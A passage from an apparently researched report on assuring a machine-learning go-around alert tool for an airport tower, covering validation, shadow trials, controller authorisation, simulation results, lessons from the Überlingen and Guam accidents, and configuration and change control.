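5. **Validation and verification.** Testers check the whole chain on data that none of the other parts has used.

The main worked example is the spacing tool whose coverage functions were discussed under scope limits. It keeps arriving aircraft a set time apart instead of a set distance, so that headwinds, which slow aircraft over the ground, no longer reduce the number of landings. Linear models predict the flying time from different distances, and gradient boosting calculates the buffer. For aircraft pairs that the coverage functions exclude, the tool uses average speeds by aircraft type and wind. If the type is too rare for an average, it uses the worst case for that wake category.

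De Petris and colleagues tested the spacing tool in two ways. In a local test, they used separate data from the same airport and checked the results for groups as well as for the total. In a generic test, they used constructed inputs, including very rare events, and compared the results with a simple model of how aircraft fly. The machine-learning version should allow smaller margins in common conditions and larger ones in rare conditions.

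They report that the tool can increase landings in peak hours by up to 5 per cent in light winds, and by more in stronger winds. This is evidence of a benefit, but they give no measured error rates. Their other two applications, a timer for departures and a method for reducing wake separation, had only been tested locally.

The framework requires at least four independent data sets, but the spacing tool and the departure timer used three, with both prediction models trained on the same set. If the first model fits that set too closely, its errors on it will be smaller than on new data, and the buffer will be too small. The coverage functions should detect this, but the tool would then have to use the cautious calculation more often.

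De Petris and colleagues also acknowledge that the selector treats features as independent, which is usually unrealistic. If an airline flies one aircraft type that the model predicts well and another that it predicts badly, the whole airline may fail the coverage check. That mistake is cautious, but the opposite one is also possible. An airline and an aircraft type could each pass while that airline's flights with that type fail. Checking combinations of features would solve both problems, but it would divide the data into smaller groups.

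Small groups are a much bigger obstacle for the go-around tool than for the spacing tool. If 149 independent pairs of arrivals produce no spacing error, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 2 per cent. An airport with 100,000 arrivals a year handles that many pairs in a day, although collecting them for a rare aircraft type takes longer. The go-around tool's recall, however, can be measured only on go-arounds, and the invented airport has fewer than one a day.

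The 2022 framework does not cover installation or monitoring in service. It was a response to EASA's first guidance, from 2021, which dealt only with Level 1. EASA has since included the spacing tool among the use cases in Issue 02 of its concept paper, and MLEAP has tested methods that the earlier guidance did not settle. EASA's September 2026 paper lists the MLEAP research alongside the agency's draft specifications and Proposed Issue 03. A provider that adopts the framework today should therefore compare it with the newer material.

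### Generalisation and robustness

A model generalises well if it performs about as well on new data as on its training data. Statistical theory can put an upper limit on the difference, called a generalisation bound. EASA gives this example:

Gap < √[(d × ln(2N / d) + ln(1 / δ)) / N]

Here *N* is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that such a model can sort into two classes in every possible way.

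The go-around tool was trained on 200,000 approaches. With δ at 5 per cent, the upper bound on the gap is 2.3 percentage points for a very simple type of model (*d* = 10) and 17 percentage points for *d* = 1,000. Both bounds are too loose to be useful here, because a tool that never raised an alert would be wrong on only 0.3 per cent of approaches.

MLEAP tried several more recent bounds. Galibert and colleagues report precise results for moderately sized neural networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks. EASA accepts that developers can instead calculate bounds from test results, without considering the model's complexity. This requires a large test set, which for recall again means many go-arounds.

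The MLEAP researchers also tried two ways of compensating for unbalanced training data in the ACAS Xu application, and neither clearly improved generalisation. Collision avoidance is a different task from predicting go-arounds, so this result does not rule out SafeOPS's use of artificial go-arounds. Developers who add artificial examples should still show that the examples improve results on real go-arounds from a separate period.

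EASA distinguishes stability, which concerns ordinary variations in the input, from robustness, which concerns adverse conditions. To test stability, the developers of the go-around tool could shift recorded radar positions by the sensor's normal error, change the wind by a few knots, and count the alerts that appear or disappear. To test robustness, they could remove radar updates or supply values outside the permitted ranges, for which the display should show "not available". EASA also wants evidence that training is stable. If two versions trained on slightly different data each predict 20 per cent of go-arounds, but not the same ones, the predictions depend too much on chance.

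Sampling many variations in this way can't prove that no harmful variation exists. Formal methods use mathematical proof instead. A proof might show, for example, that no radar error of up to 50 metres would remove the alert for a particular approach. Galibert and colleagues found that such proofs are mostly local, so a proof for one approach would not apply to the next. They recommend combining formal proofs with statistical tests, and think field trials and expert judgement alone are suitable mainly for less critical applications.

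### From the trained model to the tower's software

Developers usually convert a trained model before installing it, for instance by removing parts that only training needs or by using less precise arithmetic. EASA asks them to run the test set again on the converted model and explain any difference. Developers then test the converted model on the computer that will run it in service, and finally with the real data feeds. Tiny differences in score matter near the alert threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, a drop from 0.9001 to 0.8999 removes an alert.

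The data processing needs the same scrutiny. SafeOPS prepared its data offline, and Beller and colleagues list real-time processing as an open task. Archived data may differ from live data because radar tracks were later corrected, or because weather reports reached the tower several minutes after the time printed on them. The provider can look for these differences by replaying a month of raw data through the installed software, with the original delays, and comparing each score with the one from the developers' test.

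### A shadow trial for the go-around tool

In shadow operation, the tool runs on live data, but the staff who would act on its alerts do not see them. At the invented airport, the alerts would go to analysts in another building, and controllers and supervisors would not have access to them. Someone who has not seen the alerts would use the tower log to label each go-around.

The trial lasts 12 months, or until there have been 300 go-arounds if that takes longer. A full year covers every season and gives a useful amount of data. If the tool performs as expected at the high-precision setting, the confidence intervals will be 16 to 25 per cent for recall and 80 to 96 per cent for precision. The provider sets these measures in advance:

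| Measure | Expected in a year | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | About 7 | Stop the trial at the 15th |
| Correct alerts | 60, or 20% of go-arounds | The tool fails if the final share is below 15% |
| Correct alerts with a departure waiting | About 20 | None; used to judge the benefit |
| Alerts more than 2 seconds late | 0 | Investigate each one |
| Arrivals marked "not available" | Fewer than 1,000 | Investigate any month with more than 150 |
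| Unnoticed stoppages longer than a minute | 0 | Stop until the provider finds and corrects the cause |

The provider also reports recall and false alerts for each landing direction and weather class. If anyone changes the model, the threshold or the data processing, the year starts again.

A tool that really produces 7 false alerts a year would have a less than 1 per cent chance of being stopped by the limit of 15, while one that produces 20 would have about a 90 per cent chance. The trial can end early because of bad results but never because of good ones. If the provider could stop as soon as the figures looked good, it might stop after a lucky month and overestimate the tool's performance.

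A year without an unnoticed stoppage is weak evidence that the system meets the safety objective of less than one in 10 years. It shows only that the rate is probably below three a year, and the provider would need about 30 years without one to demonstrate the objective this way. It is more practical to freeze or disconnect each data feed on purpose and check that the display shows the fault.

Because nobody acts on the alerts in a shadow trial, it also can't show whether controllers would notice an alert, understand it and hold the departure in time, or whether they would watch arrivals less closely after months of mostly correct alerts. At the high-precision setting, the tool's benefit disappears if late responses to the go-arounds it misses rise from 1 to 1.25 per cent. Even perfect trial results would provide no evidence about whether that rise would occur.

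## Making sure a person authorises the mitigation

Once controllers can see the alerts, the assurance case has to cover what happens between an alert and a mitigation. The authorisation gate, where a person approves or refuses the mitigation, needs as much care as the model. If the controller has neither the time nor the information to question an alert, the gate only adds delay.

### From alert to action

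Holding a departure because of a predicted go-around takes four acts: raising the alert, proposing a mitigation, authorising it and carrying it out. The version of the tool determines who performs each of them:

| Act | Alert only | Alert with recommended action | Automatic stop lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the alert | Software | Software | Software |
| Proposing the hold | Controller | Software | Software |
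| Authorising the hold | Controller | Controller | Nobody |
| Carrying out the hold | Controller, by withholding the clearance | Controller, by withholding the clearance | Software |

The automatic lights turn red without the controller's authorisation, even if the controller is busy with another aircraft. The controller can only switch them off afterwards. To require authorisation, the supplier would have to make the lights wait for the controller's confirmation.

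The *Automation roadmap* from Europe's SESAR JU research programme describes three human roles. An "enhanced decision-maker" makes every decision, using automation's overview of the feasible options. A "director" evaluates the one solution that automation ranks best, improves it if necessary and has the final say. A "supervisor" decides which tasks to leave to automation and can override it. A supervisor does not authorise each action, so a provider whose controllers have this role cannot claim that a person approves every mitigation.

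### Rules for the gate

With the alert-only tool, the controller holds a departure by not giving a clearance, which leaves no trace in the recordings. The invented airport therefore adds two buttons to the display, "hold" and "reject". Pressing "hold" marks the departure's call sign until the controller releases it, so that a colleague who takes over the position can see that the aircraft is waiting for a reason. The provider sets these rules:

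| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may authorise? | The tower controller responsible for the runway, whose name is in the duty log |
| What may the controller authorise? | Keeping a departure at its holding point |
| What must the controller see? | The arrival's call sign and distance, the position of the next departure, and whether the data are current |
| What if nobody answers? | The display sounds once after five seconds; the tool takes no action and logs the alert as unanswered |
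| How does the controller refuse? | With one press; the controller adds a reason later, when traffic allows |
| What stops the software from acting first? | The alert computer can send data only to the display and the log, and has no connection to the lights or the radio |

The software never counts an unanswered alert as authorisation. A departure without a clearance has to stay where it is, so an unanswered alert does no harm by itself. But a controller who has not noticed the alert may still clear the departure, and the software will not prevent it. The supplier could make the software block the clearance until somebody answers, but it would then be holding the departure without a person's authorisation.

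The airport will need a stronger barrier if it later connects the tool to the stop lights. A small conventional program could switch on the lights only after a controller has pressed "hold" for that departure, and ignore any press more than 15 seconds old. Engineers can test this program by sending it thousands of alerts without pressing "hold" and checking that the lights stay off.

The log should store what the display showed as well as the model's score. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, by the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), calls for a reliable way to reconstruct what an operator saw at any given time. It also calls for laws that keep operational data out of criminal and administrative proceedings against individuals. This protection affects how well the gate works, because controllers will find it easiest to accept every alert if managers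 count rejections against them.

### What the gate can and cannot stop

About a third of the 67 alerts a year at the high-precision setting appear while a departure is waiting. A controller therefore has to decide whether to authorise a hold about 22 times a year, and about two of those alerts are false.

The gate will probably stop few of the unnecessary holds, because the controller has little to compare a prediction with. Suppose controllers reject one alert in ten without being able to tell which are false. They would avoid one unnecessary hold every four or five years, but lose two useful holds every year. For this mitigation, a gate that people use to second-guess the model could do more harm than good.

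Requiring a controller to authorise the mitigation is more useful when the controller has information that the tool lacks. For example, the departure may already be rolling, or an aircraft may have stopped with its nose over the holding point. In either case, the prediction may be correct, but the mitigation would be wrong. The provider should therefore train controllers to check whether a hold is possible and safe, rather than to guess whether the crew will go around.

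The gate has no effect on the 240 go-arounds a year that come without an alert, because there is nothing to authorise. It also cannot help when the tool has stopped without anyone noticing.

### The time budget

An aircraft 4 nautical miles from the runway at 140 knots arrives in about 103 seconds. The deadline for holding the departure is when the controller would normally clear it for take-off, which comes much earlier, well within the 77 seconds of lead time. In *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support*, Beller, Özer and colleagues simulated a busy runway where this clearance came when the next arrival was 2.7 miles away. At 140 knots, an aircraft gets from 4 miles to 2.7 miles in 33 seconds.

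The invented airport could divide those 33 seconds as follows:

| Step | Seconds | Arrival's distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data up to 8 seconds old, and a display delay of up to 2 seconds | 10 | 3.6 miles |
| Controller notices the alert | 5 | 3.4 miles |
| Controller reads it and checks where the departure is | 6 | 3.2 miles |
| Controller decides and presses "hold" | 4 | 3.0 miles |
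| Margin | 8 | 2.7 miles |

The first row uses limits that the provider has already set. The controller's times are assumptions, and the provider has to replace them with measurements from the simulator. The margin is so small that a controller who is giving another crew a long instruction when the alert appears could use all of it.

There is no time for a supervisor to approve the hold as well. If that took 15 seconds, the approval would come after 40 seconds, when the arrival would be 2.4 miles from the runway and the departure would probably already have been cleared.

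### The SafeOPS simulation

The simulation was part of the SafeOPS project. Five controllers took part in workshops between June and August 2022. Each watched a mock radar screen and gave instructions to an operator, who steered two simulated aircraft, one arriving at and one departing from the same runway. Arrivals were 5 miles apart in poor visibility, and the go-around route conflicted with the departure route, as it can at Munich.

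The predictions did not come from a model. The team scripted them to appear when the arrival was 6, 4 or 2 miles from the runway. In half of the scenarios with a prediction it was correct, and the aircraft broke off its landing at 0.9 miles unless the controller intervened earlier. In the other half it was false. The controllers' responses to correct predictions gave these results:

| Prediction | Closest distance between the aircraft | Controller's actions in total | Actions with both aircraft in the air | Did the departure use its planned gap? |
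|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,579 m | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| At 2 miles | 3,837 m | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| At 4 miles | 4,514 m | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| At 6 miles | 5,482 m | 5 | 1 | No |

Without a prediction, the two aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other horizontally while less than 300 metres apart vertically. The rules require at least 3 nautical miles horizontally or 300 metres vertically. The controllers had to turn the arriving aircraft, keep the departing one flying straight ahead, and coordinate both changes with the next controller.

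A prediction at 2 miles changed nothing, because the departure already had its take-off clearance. Beller and colleagues attribute the small difference in distance to the imprecision of the experiment. When the prediction came at 6 miles, the controllers kept the departure off the runway and let the arrival continue. The two aircraft stayed well apart, but the departure missed its gap.

At 4 miles, the controllers used a tactic that is relevant to the invented tower. They withheld take-off clearance from the departure, which was already lined up on the runway, and ordered the arrival to go around because the runway was blocked. They cleared the departure after the arrival had turned away. The two aircraft were more than 1,000 metres apart in height. However, the controllers had to do the same when the prediction was false, so they sent away an aircraft that would have landed. False predictions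 did not worsen separation at any distance, but they reduced capacity at 4 and 6 miles and added work at 4 miles.

### A gap in the invented airport's procedure

Under the invented airport's safety case, the only permitted mitigation is to keep a departure at its holding point. At the maximum of 28 arrivals an hour, the aircraft are about 5 miles apart on average, as they were in the simulation. The alert for one arrival therefore comes about 26 seconds after the previous arrival has crossed the start of the runway. If the controller has told the departure to line up behind the landing aircraft, the departure may already be on the runway when the alert appears, too late for the permitted mitigation.

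If controllers then responded to the alerts as the SafeOPS controllers did, false alerts would cause about two extra go-arounds a year at the high-precision setting. At the high-recall setting, the 997 false alerts would cause about 330 extra go-arounds, more than doubling the airport's total.

The tower would also lose its best check on the model, because once the controller orders a go-around, nobody can know whether the crew would have landed. Beller, Kurth and colleagues (2022), in *Impact Evaluation of the Developed Decision Support Concept*, acknowledge that telling correct predictions from false ones in such cases would take a detailed investigation afterwards.

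The provider could move the alert to 6 miles, but the Munich model caught only 8 per cent of go-arounds at that distance. The provider could also forbid controllers from lining up a departure until the next arrival is within 3.6 miles, by which point any alert should have appeared. The departure would then have 23 seconds to line up before its usual take-off clearance, and the tower might handle fewer departures in its busiest hours.

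The invented airport chooses the line-up rule, which keeps the claim in its safety case true. But controllers who wait until the arriving aircraft is 3.6 miles out before every line-up may come to treat the absence of an alert as permission. Beller and colleagues rule out basing line-up or take-off clearances on the absence of an alert, because the tool misses too many go-arounds. The provider therefore has to test in the simulator whether controllers still judge the approach for themselves at that point.

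### How people respond to alerts

The SafeOPS simulation cannot show how controllers behave after a year with the tool. It left out missed go-arounds and human factors, assumed that controllers were willing to use the predictions, and covered a single traffic situation. A follow-up paper, *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024), automated the assessment and covered a wider range of conditions. It confirmed that the new procedure could increase separation when the model predicts a go-around. This strengthens the evidence about the aircraft's flight paths, but not about controllers' long-term behaviour.

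The SafeOPS poster *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions* calls over-confidence in the predictions "highly unlikely", an estimate based on the expert judgement of a group of controllers. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of other AI systems in which human overseers failed to notice wrong outputs or to intervene effectively, and others in which the overseers introduced errors themselves. It warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. These findings show that automation bias is a realistic risk, but they do not give a rate that a provider could use in a tower's safety case.

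Aviation has field data on the opposite error, disregarding a correct alert. Eurocontrol studied how pilots respond to resolution advisories, the climb or descend instructions from TCAS, using 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. According to *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020), a joint statement by the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), pilots followed 38 per cent of the advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34 per cent of cases. In a later version of the study, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) also conclude that pilots often do not fly advisories correctly.

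The radar study did not examine pilots' reasons for not following advisories. A survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, by Eurocontrol and the airline association IATA, found that the main reason, in 45 per cent of cases, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft. In the survey, 15 per cent of advisories were not followed and 6 per cent led to an opposite response. These figures are much lower than the radar study's, perhaps because a pilot can remember a slow or weak response as compliance.

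A tower controller who trusts the view from the window over the alert could make the same mistake and reject many correct predictions.

Nuisance alerts make this more likely. At the high-precision setting, about 45 of the 67 alerts a year appear when no departure is waiting, so controllers could learn that most alerts need no action. If the provider suppresses these alerts, each controller in a tower of 20 would see about one alert a year. They would be unlikely to develop habitual trust at that rate, but they might forget the procedure. Eurocontrol recommends regular simulator training for TCAS, with realistic scenarios that crews do not know in advance, and the same approach would suit the tower.

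Passive monitoring would become a bigger problem if the model improved. The *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) from IFATCA, the controllers' federation, warns that people lose the skills they need for unexpected events if a system rarely requires them to intervene. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA had similar concerns. These are informed opinions, not measurements. At 20 per cent recall, the model misses enough go-arounds to keep controllers in practice, but at 90 per cent they would find only 30 a year without an alert, or one or two per controller.

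### Who should have the last word

ECA and IFALPA want AI systems to present pilots with options, never a fixed outcome. They want the pilot to choose which option to take, if any, to start the action, and to be able to override any automation that takes input from an AI system. They also want controllers to be able to challenge AI outputs, and a human to have final authority. IFATCA similarly wants AI output to reach controllers as information, and wants controllers and supervisors to make the final decisions.

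The bodies also have a professional interest in keeping this authority, but their argument about responsibility does not depend on that interest. IFATCA argues that controllers cannot reasonably be held fully accountable for errors from opaque automation that they had no influence over. Responsibility should be shared with designers, manufacturers, regulators and service providers according to how much each knew and controlled. A gate that gives the controller all the blame along with the final decision would violate this principle.

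EASA does not consider having a human "in the loop" enough by itself. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For the go-around tool, a complete answer would include the eight-second margin in the time budget.

Another objection is that authorisation can take too long, which is why pilots do not ask permission to follow TCAS. The collision between a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 shows what can happen when a person's instruction competes with an automatic one. According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS advisory to climb and a controller's instruction to descend almost simultaneously. The controller repeated the instruction 14 seconds later.

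The timeline of the final minute from the German accident investigators, the BFU, records confusion in the cockpit, including the remarks "It says 'climb'" and "He is guiding us down". The crew followed the controller and descended. The Boeing's crew also descended, as their own advisory required, and the aircraft collided about half a minute after the controller's second instruction. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

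The investigators blamed others as well as the Tupolev's crew. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service, received the most criticism, including for its controller training and safety management. The BFU also found that international rules on responding to advisories were ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers interpreted the rules differently.

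The BFU concluded that crews must follow an advisory without delay and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could leave too little time to avoid the other aircraft and would defeat the purpose of TCAS. The UK CAA's current rule, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

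This rule does not remove human authority altogether. Regulators have authorised the manoeuvre in advance for every crew, and a pilot still carries it out. But it conflicts with the principle that automation should only ever offer options. IFALPA holds that principle for AI systems, yet it joined IFATCA in urging pilots to act on advisories promptly and correctly. The two positions are compatible if the need for case-by-case authorisation depends on the situation, and TCAS differs from the go-around tool in three ways that matter:

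- **Time.** A TCAS advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The tower controller has about 33 seconds before the usual take-off clearance, and missing that deadline returns the tower to the way it worked before the tool.
- **Coordination.** The two aircraft's TCAS units agree on opposite manoeuvres, so a crew that follows its own judgement can fly into the other aircraft's escape path. The go-around alert has no such partner.
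- **Knowledge of the situation.** TCAS works from direct measurements of the other aircraft. The go-around tool predicts what a crew will do and may not know where the departure is.

Advance authorisation is therefore justified for TCAS but not for the go-around tool, at least while the departure might already be on the runway. The lesson of Überlingen for the tower is that the provider must decide beforehand which instruction has priority. If the airport adds automatic stop lights, a crew could receive a spoken clearance to enter the runway while facing a red light. The procedure must require the aircraft to stay where it is until the controller has switched off the light and repeated the clearance.

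### Earning safety credit for the human check

A provider takes safety credit for a human check when it relies on the check in its safety case to make a hazardous failure less frequent. To justify this, the provider needs to show that the controller has time to act, information that does not come from the tool, and the authority to refuse. A job description and a training certificate are not enough. The provider then has to measure how often controllers make the right decision under realistic conditions. Gaube and colleagues similarly define the effectiveness of oversight as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm.

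The provider needs to take credit for the controller's decision when an alert is late, but not when a false alert only delays a departure. Its safety objective is that a controller will try to stop an aircraft during its take-off roll because of an alert less than once in 100 years. If an alert appears during a take-off roll once every two years, the provider meets this objective only if controllers make the wrong decision in fewer than one case in 50.

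To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the provider would need 149 independent simulator trials without a wrong decision. With 20 controllers, each would do seven or eight trials, and the later ones would provide weaker evidence because a controller who has seen the situation before will expect it.

A design change could make the evidence much easier to obtain. If software withdrew nine out of ten such alerts as soon as the departure began to move, a controller would face one only every 20 years. The objective would then allow a wrong decision in one case in five, and 14 trials without an error would be enough. Engineers would also need to test the withdrawal function, but they can repeat those tests thousands of times without taking up controllers' time.

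This approach does not work for missed go-arounds. A rise in late responses from 1 to 1.25 per cent would cancel the tool's benefit. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise would need about 28,000 missed go-arounds with the tool and as many without it. The invented airport has about 80 missed go-arounds a year in which a departure has just taken off, so collecting the cases with the tool would take about 350 years.

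A smaller simulator trial can still detect a large loss of vigilance. If controllers respond late to 5 per cent of the go-arounds that the tool misses, 59 independent trials would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one late response. The trials should take place after controllers have used the tool for months, and should be hidden in ordinary sessions, since a controller who expects a go-around will watch for it.

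The provider can therefore claim a measured benefit from the controller's check when alerts are late, but not when they are missed. For missed alerts, its argument has to rely on controllers continuing to watch every arrival, with logs of their responses in service as a further check.

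## Controlling changes to the model and its thresholds

The shadow trial and the simulator sessions produce evidence about one version of the tool. If the model, the threshold or the display later changes, some of that evidence may no longer apply, although the assurance case will look the same. The provider therefore needs an exact record of the version it approved and a procedure for changing the tool.

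### The configuration baseline

The configuration baseline is the approved set of model, thresholds, data processing and site settings to which the assurance case applies. For the go-around tool, it could contain these items:

| Item | Approved state | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | One numbered version | The supplier reissues the file with less precise arithmetic |
| Threshold for each site | 0.9 at this airport, for both landing directions | A technician copies the value from another airport |
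| Input processing | The software that turns radar and weather data into inputs | A new release fills gaps in a radar track instead of reporting them |
| Training data version | The approaches and labels that the developers used | Someone corrects labels in the archive, and nobody can rebuild the model |
| Display settings | Colours, the "not available" message, and a sound after five seconds | A controller turns the sound down at night |
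| Inhibited areas | The places and conditions in which the tool deliberately raises no alert | A manager widens one after complaints about nuisance alerts |
| User permissions | Supervisors see alerts but no scores; one named person can edit settings | The supplier's engineer keeps an administrator password after installation |

For each file, the provider also stores a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different code.

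The items depend on each other, so the provider approves them as a set. A threshold of 0.9 has a known effect only with one particular model. If the supplier retrains the model with fewer artificial go-arounds, the same approaches may receive lower scores, and the old threshold would then produce fewer alerts.

Sridhar and colleagues likewise include models, data sets and the user interface in the baseline of their airborne system. They give retraining and interface changes as examples of major updates, so a provider that follows them should add threshold changes. In their trial they kept versions of the model and data, but they had no structured process for updates after certification because the system was experimental. A tower needs both a version history and an update process, because a record of what changed does not show whether the change was acceptable.

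### Why a threshold is more than a setting

Changing a threshold can have a larger effect than retraining the model. A retrained model may raise almost the same alerts as the old one, but switching the tower from the high-precision setting to the high-recall setting raises the number of alerts from 67 to 1,177 a year without changing the model file. Staff can also make or undo a threshold change in seconds, whereas retraining takes much longer and produces a new file that is easy to notice.

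With those extra alerts, the provider would also need more evidence that controllers make the right decisions. The safety case assumes that an alert appears during a take-off roll once every two years. If such alerts increase in proportion to the total, there will be almost nine a year. The objective is less than one attempted stop in 100 years, so controllers could then make the wrong decision in only about one case in 880, instead of one in 50. To show this, the provider would need about 2,600 simulator trials without an error, instead of 149.

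Raising the threshold looks cautious because it reduces false alerts, but it also removes correct ones that controllers may have come to expect.

### Korean Air flight 801

An accident on the US island of Guam shows how far a setting can weaken an alert, even in a system without machine learning. On the night of 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill about 3 miles from the airport while descending to land, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined why the approach radar system had raised no alert.

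The FAA's minimum safe altitude warning compares an aircraft's height with a safe minimum for its position. If the aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the controller sees and hears an alert and can warn the crew. At Guam, this protection originally extended 55 nautical miles from the radar. Controllers believed that many of the alerts were false, and in 1993 FAA technicians developed software that inhibited all alerts within 54 miles, leaving only a one-mile-wide ring at the outer edge. This removed about 96 per cent of the protected area, including the airport and the approaches to it.

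The Guam radar facility submitted the change, the FAA's regional office approved it, and the FAA's technical centre modified the software, which the facility began using in February 1995. FAA representatives described the change as a temporary way to reduce nuisance alerts, but when the NTSB asked for documents, the agency could not explain the specific reasons for it.

The FAA then missed several chances to correct the setting. Its quality assurance staff recorded the inhibition in July 1995, but only as an "informational" item, which required no follow-up. An FAA representative explained that the agency then had no established policy on operating the system. FAA inspectors also reviewed Guam that month as part of a national check of warning settings, which the agency later reported as complete. New software in April 1996 contained the same inhibition, and a second quality assurance report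 in April 1997 did not mention it.

The NTSB had already warned about large inhibited areas. In 1989, a Boeing 737 hit power cables near Kansas City's airport without triggering an alert, because it was inside such an area. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep these areas as small as possible, and in October 1993 the FAA reported that it had issued guidance. The NTSB closed its recommendation as satisfied in January 1994, the same month the FAA delivered the modified software to Guam.

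Investigators simulated the flight with the original settings and found that an alert would have appeared 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the radar controller to call the tower, the tower to warn the crew, and the crew to avoid the hill. It also found that the FAA's quality assurance for the system was inadequate and that the inhibition had contributed to the accident. The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) lists the same conclusion as number 22. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter to the head of the FAA, gives the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor it effectively.

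The simulation shows that the alert would have appeared, but not that the controller would have acted on it. The radar controller had stopped monitoring the flight, and a second system's silent warning, 6 seconds before the crash, went unnoticed. The FAA restored the inhibited alerts 17 days after the accident and adjusted the settings to reduce false ones, yet controllers still received about 18 nuisance alerts a day. A controller used to that many might have reacted slowly to a real one. The original complaint about nuisance alerts was therefore reasonable, but inhibiting the alerts also removed the protection they provided.

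The change at Guam went through a request, an approval and a software release, so a provider with a formal process could still repeat the mistake. The NTSB's account contains no analysis of the protection the change would remove and no end date for the change.

### A change procedure for the tower

The invented airport uses the same procedure for every item in the baseline:

1. The requester describes the change and the reason for it. A temporary change must have an end date.
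2. A safety specialist goes through the assurance case claim by claim and marks the evidence that depends on the old version.
3. Engineers replay a fixed set of recorded arrivals through the old and new versions and compare the alerts.
4. A named manager who did not request the change approves or rejects it, using the impact analysis and the test results.
5. Engineers release the new version in stages, first in shadow operation, then in quiet hours, then at all times.
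6. If something goes wrong, the tower returns to the previous baseline.

The fixed data set should contain the raw feeds from a full year, such as the year of the shadow trial. Because both versions process the same arrivals, any difference in their alerts comes from the change. Engineers have to compare individual alerts as well as totals, because two models can each predict 60 go-arounds without predicting the same ones. If the new model misses any go-arounds that the old one correctly predicted, the engineers should find out why before anyone approves it.

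A retrained model also needs a test on arrivals that its developers have not used, because they will have seen earlier results from the fixed data set.

Staged release lets engineers detect different faults, such as a flood of false alerts or a display that does not work. They could not detect a moderate fall in recall, because four weeks of shadow operation would include only about 23 go-arounds, of which the tool should predict about five.

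The tower supervisor may order a return to the previous baseline at any time without approval. Engineers then restore the whole set, because nobody has tested the old model with the new threshold. The supervisor may also switch the tool off, in which case the display shows "not available" and controllers follow the fallback procedure. But the supervisor may not adjust the threshold to reduce the number of alerts.

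When a temporary change reaches its end date, the software restores the previous setting unless the manager has approved an extension. This is meant to prevent cases like Guam, where the temporary inhibition lasted two and a half years.

### Four changes and what each requires

The impact analysis determines how much re-approval a change needs. The provider also notifies its authority of planned changes, as Regulation 2017/373 requires. These four examples show how widely the work can vary:

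| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | Re-approval before use |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the threshold to the high-recall setting | Alert numbers, late alerts and controllers' behaviour | A revised safety assessment, a replay of the fixed data set and new simulator trials |
| Using the tool on a new runway | Nearly all of it, including the scope statement | A new assurance case for that runway, with its own training data and shadow trial |
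| Retraining on recent data, with the same inputs and scope | Test results, calibration and the choice of threshold | Tests on unseen data, a new threshold and shadow operation alongside the old model |
| A supplier's update to a data feed | Tests of the input processing, and the time budget | A comparison of the old and new feeds; if the alerts differ, the same tests as for retraining |

The lower threshold needs no new training data, and engineers can calculate its effect on past arrivals in minutes from the stored scores. Most of the work is checking whether controllers still watch every arrival when the tool predicts 180 of the 300 go-arounds.

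Adding a runway requires the most work, even if the supplier can install the tool there in an afternoon. The developers have no examples of approaches to the new runway, and departing aircraft may wait in different places. If the airport's 300 go-arounds a year are split equally between two runways, each runway will provide only 150 for testing.

In the first shadow trial, any change to the model restarted the one-year period. If the provider applies that rule to every retrained model, the newest training data will be at least a year old when the model enters service. The old model can stay in use during this time, so waiting does little harm unless monitoring shows that its predictions are getting worse.

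A change to the data feed is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the tool itself stays the same. Suppose the radar supplier starts smoothing the position data, which delays each position by two seconds. This delay cuts the controller's margin for holding a departure from eight seconds to six. If the supplier adds the time stamp after the smoothing, the tool's check for old data will not detect the delay. Replaying recordings will not reveal it either, because they come from the old feed. The provider has to compare both feeds side by side, so its contract should require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old feed available during the comparison.

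### Checking the live configuration

An approved baseline protects the tower only if the tool in service matches it. After the Guam accident, the FAA had to find out what its warning systems were actually running. The NTSB's *FAA's Review and Corrective Actions Concerning National MSAW Program*, an exhibit from the investigation, describes how the FAA did this at the 130 facilities with the same type of system.

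In November 1997, the FAA gave one engineering group sole authority over the settings. Each facility sent the group a copy of the program it was using. A specialist spent about two days checking the safety-critical values line by line, corrected any errors, and repeated the check until none remained. A second group reviewed the values, and the facility received a test scenario to confirm that its alerts worked. At that rate, one specialist would need about 260 working days to check all 130 facilities once. By January 1998, the team had evaluated 38 of them.

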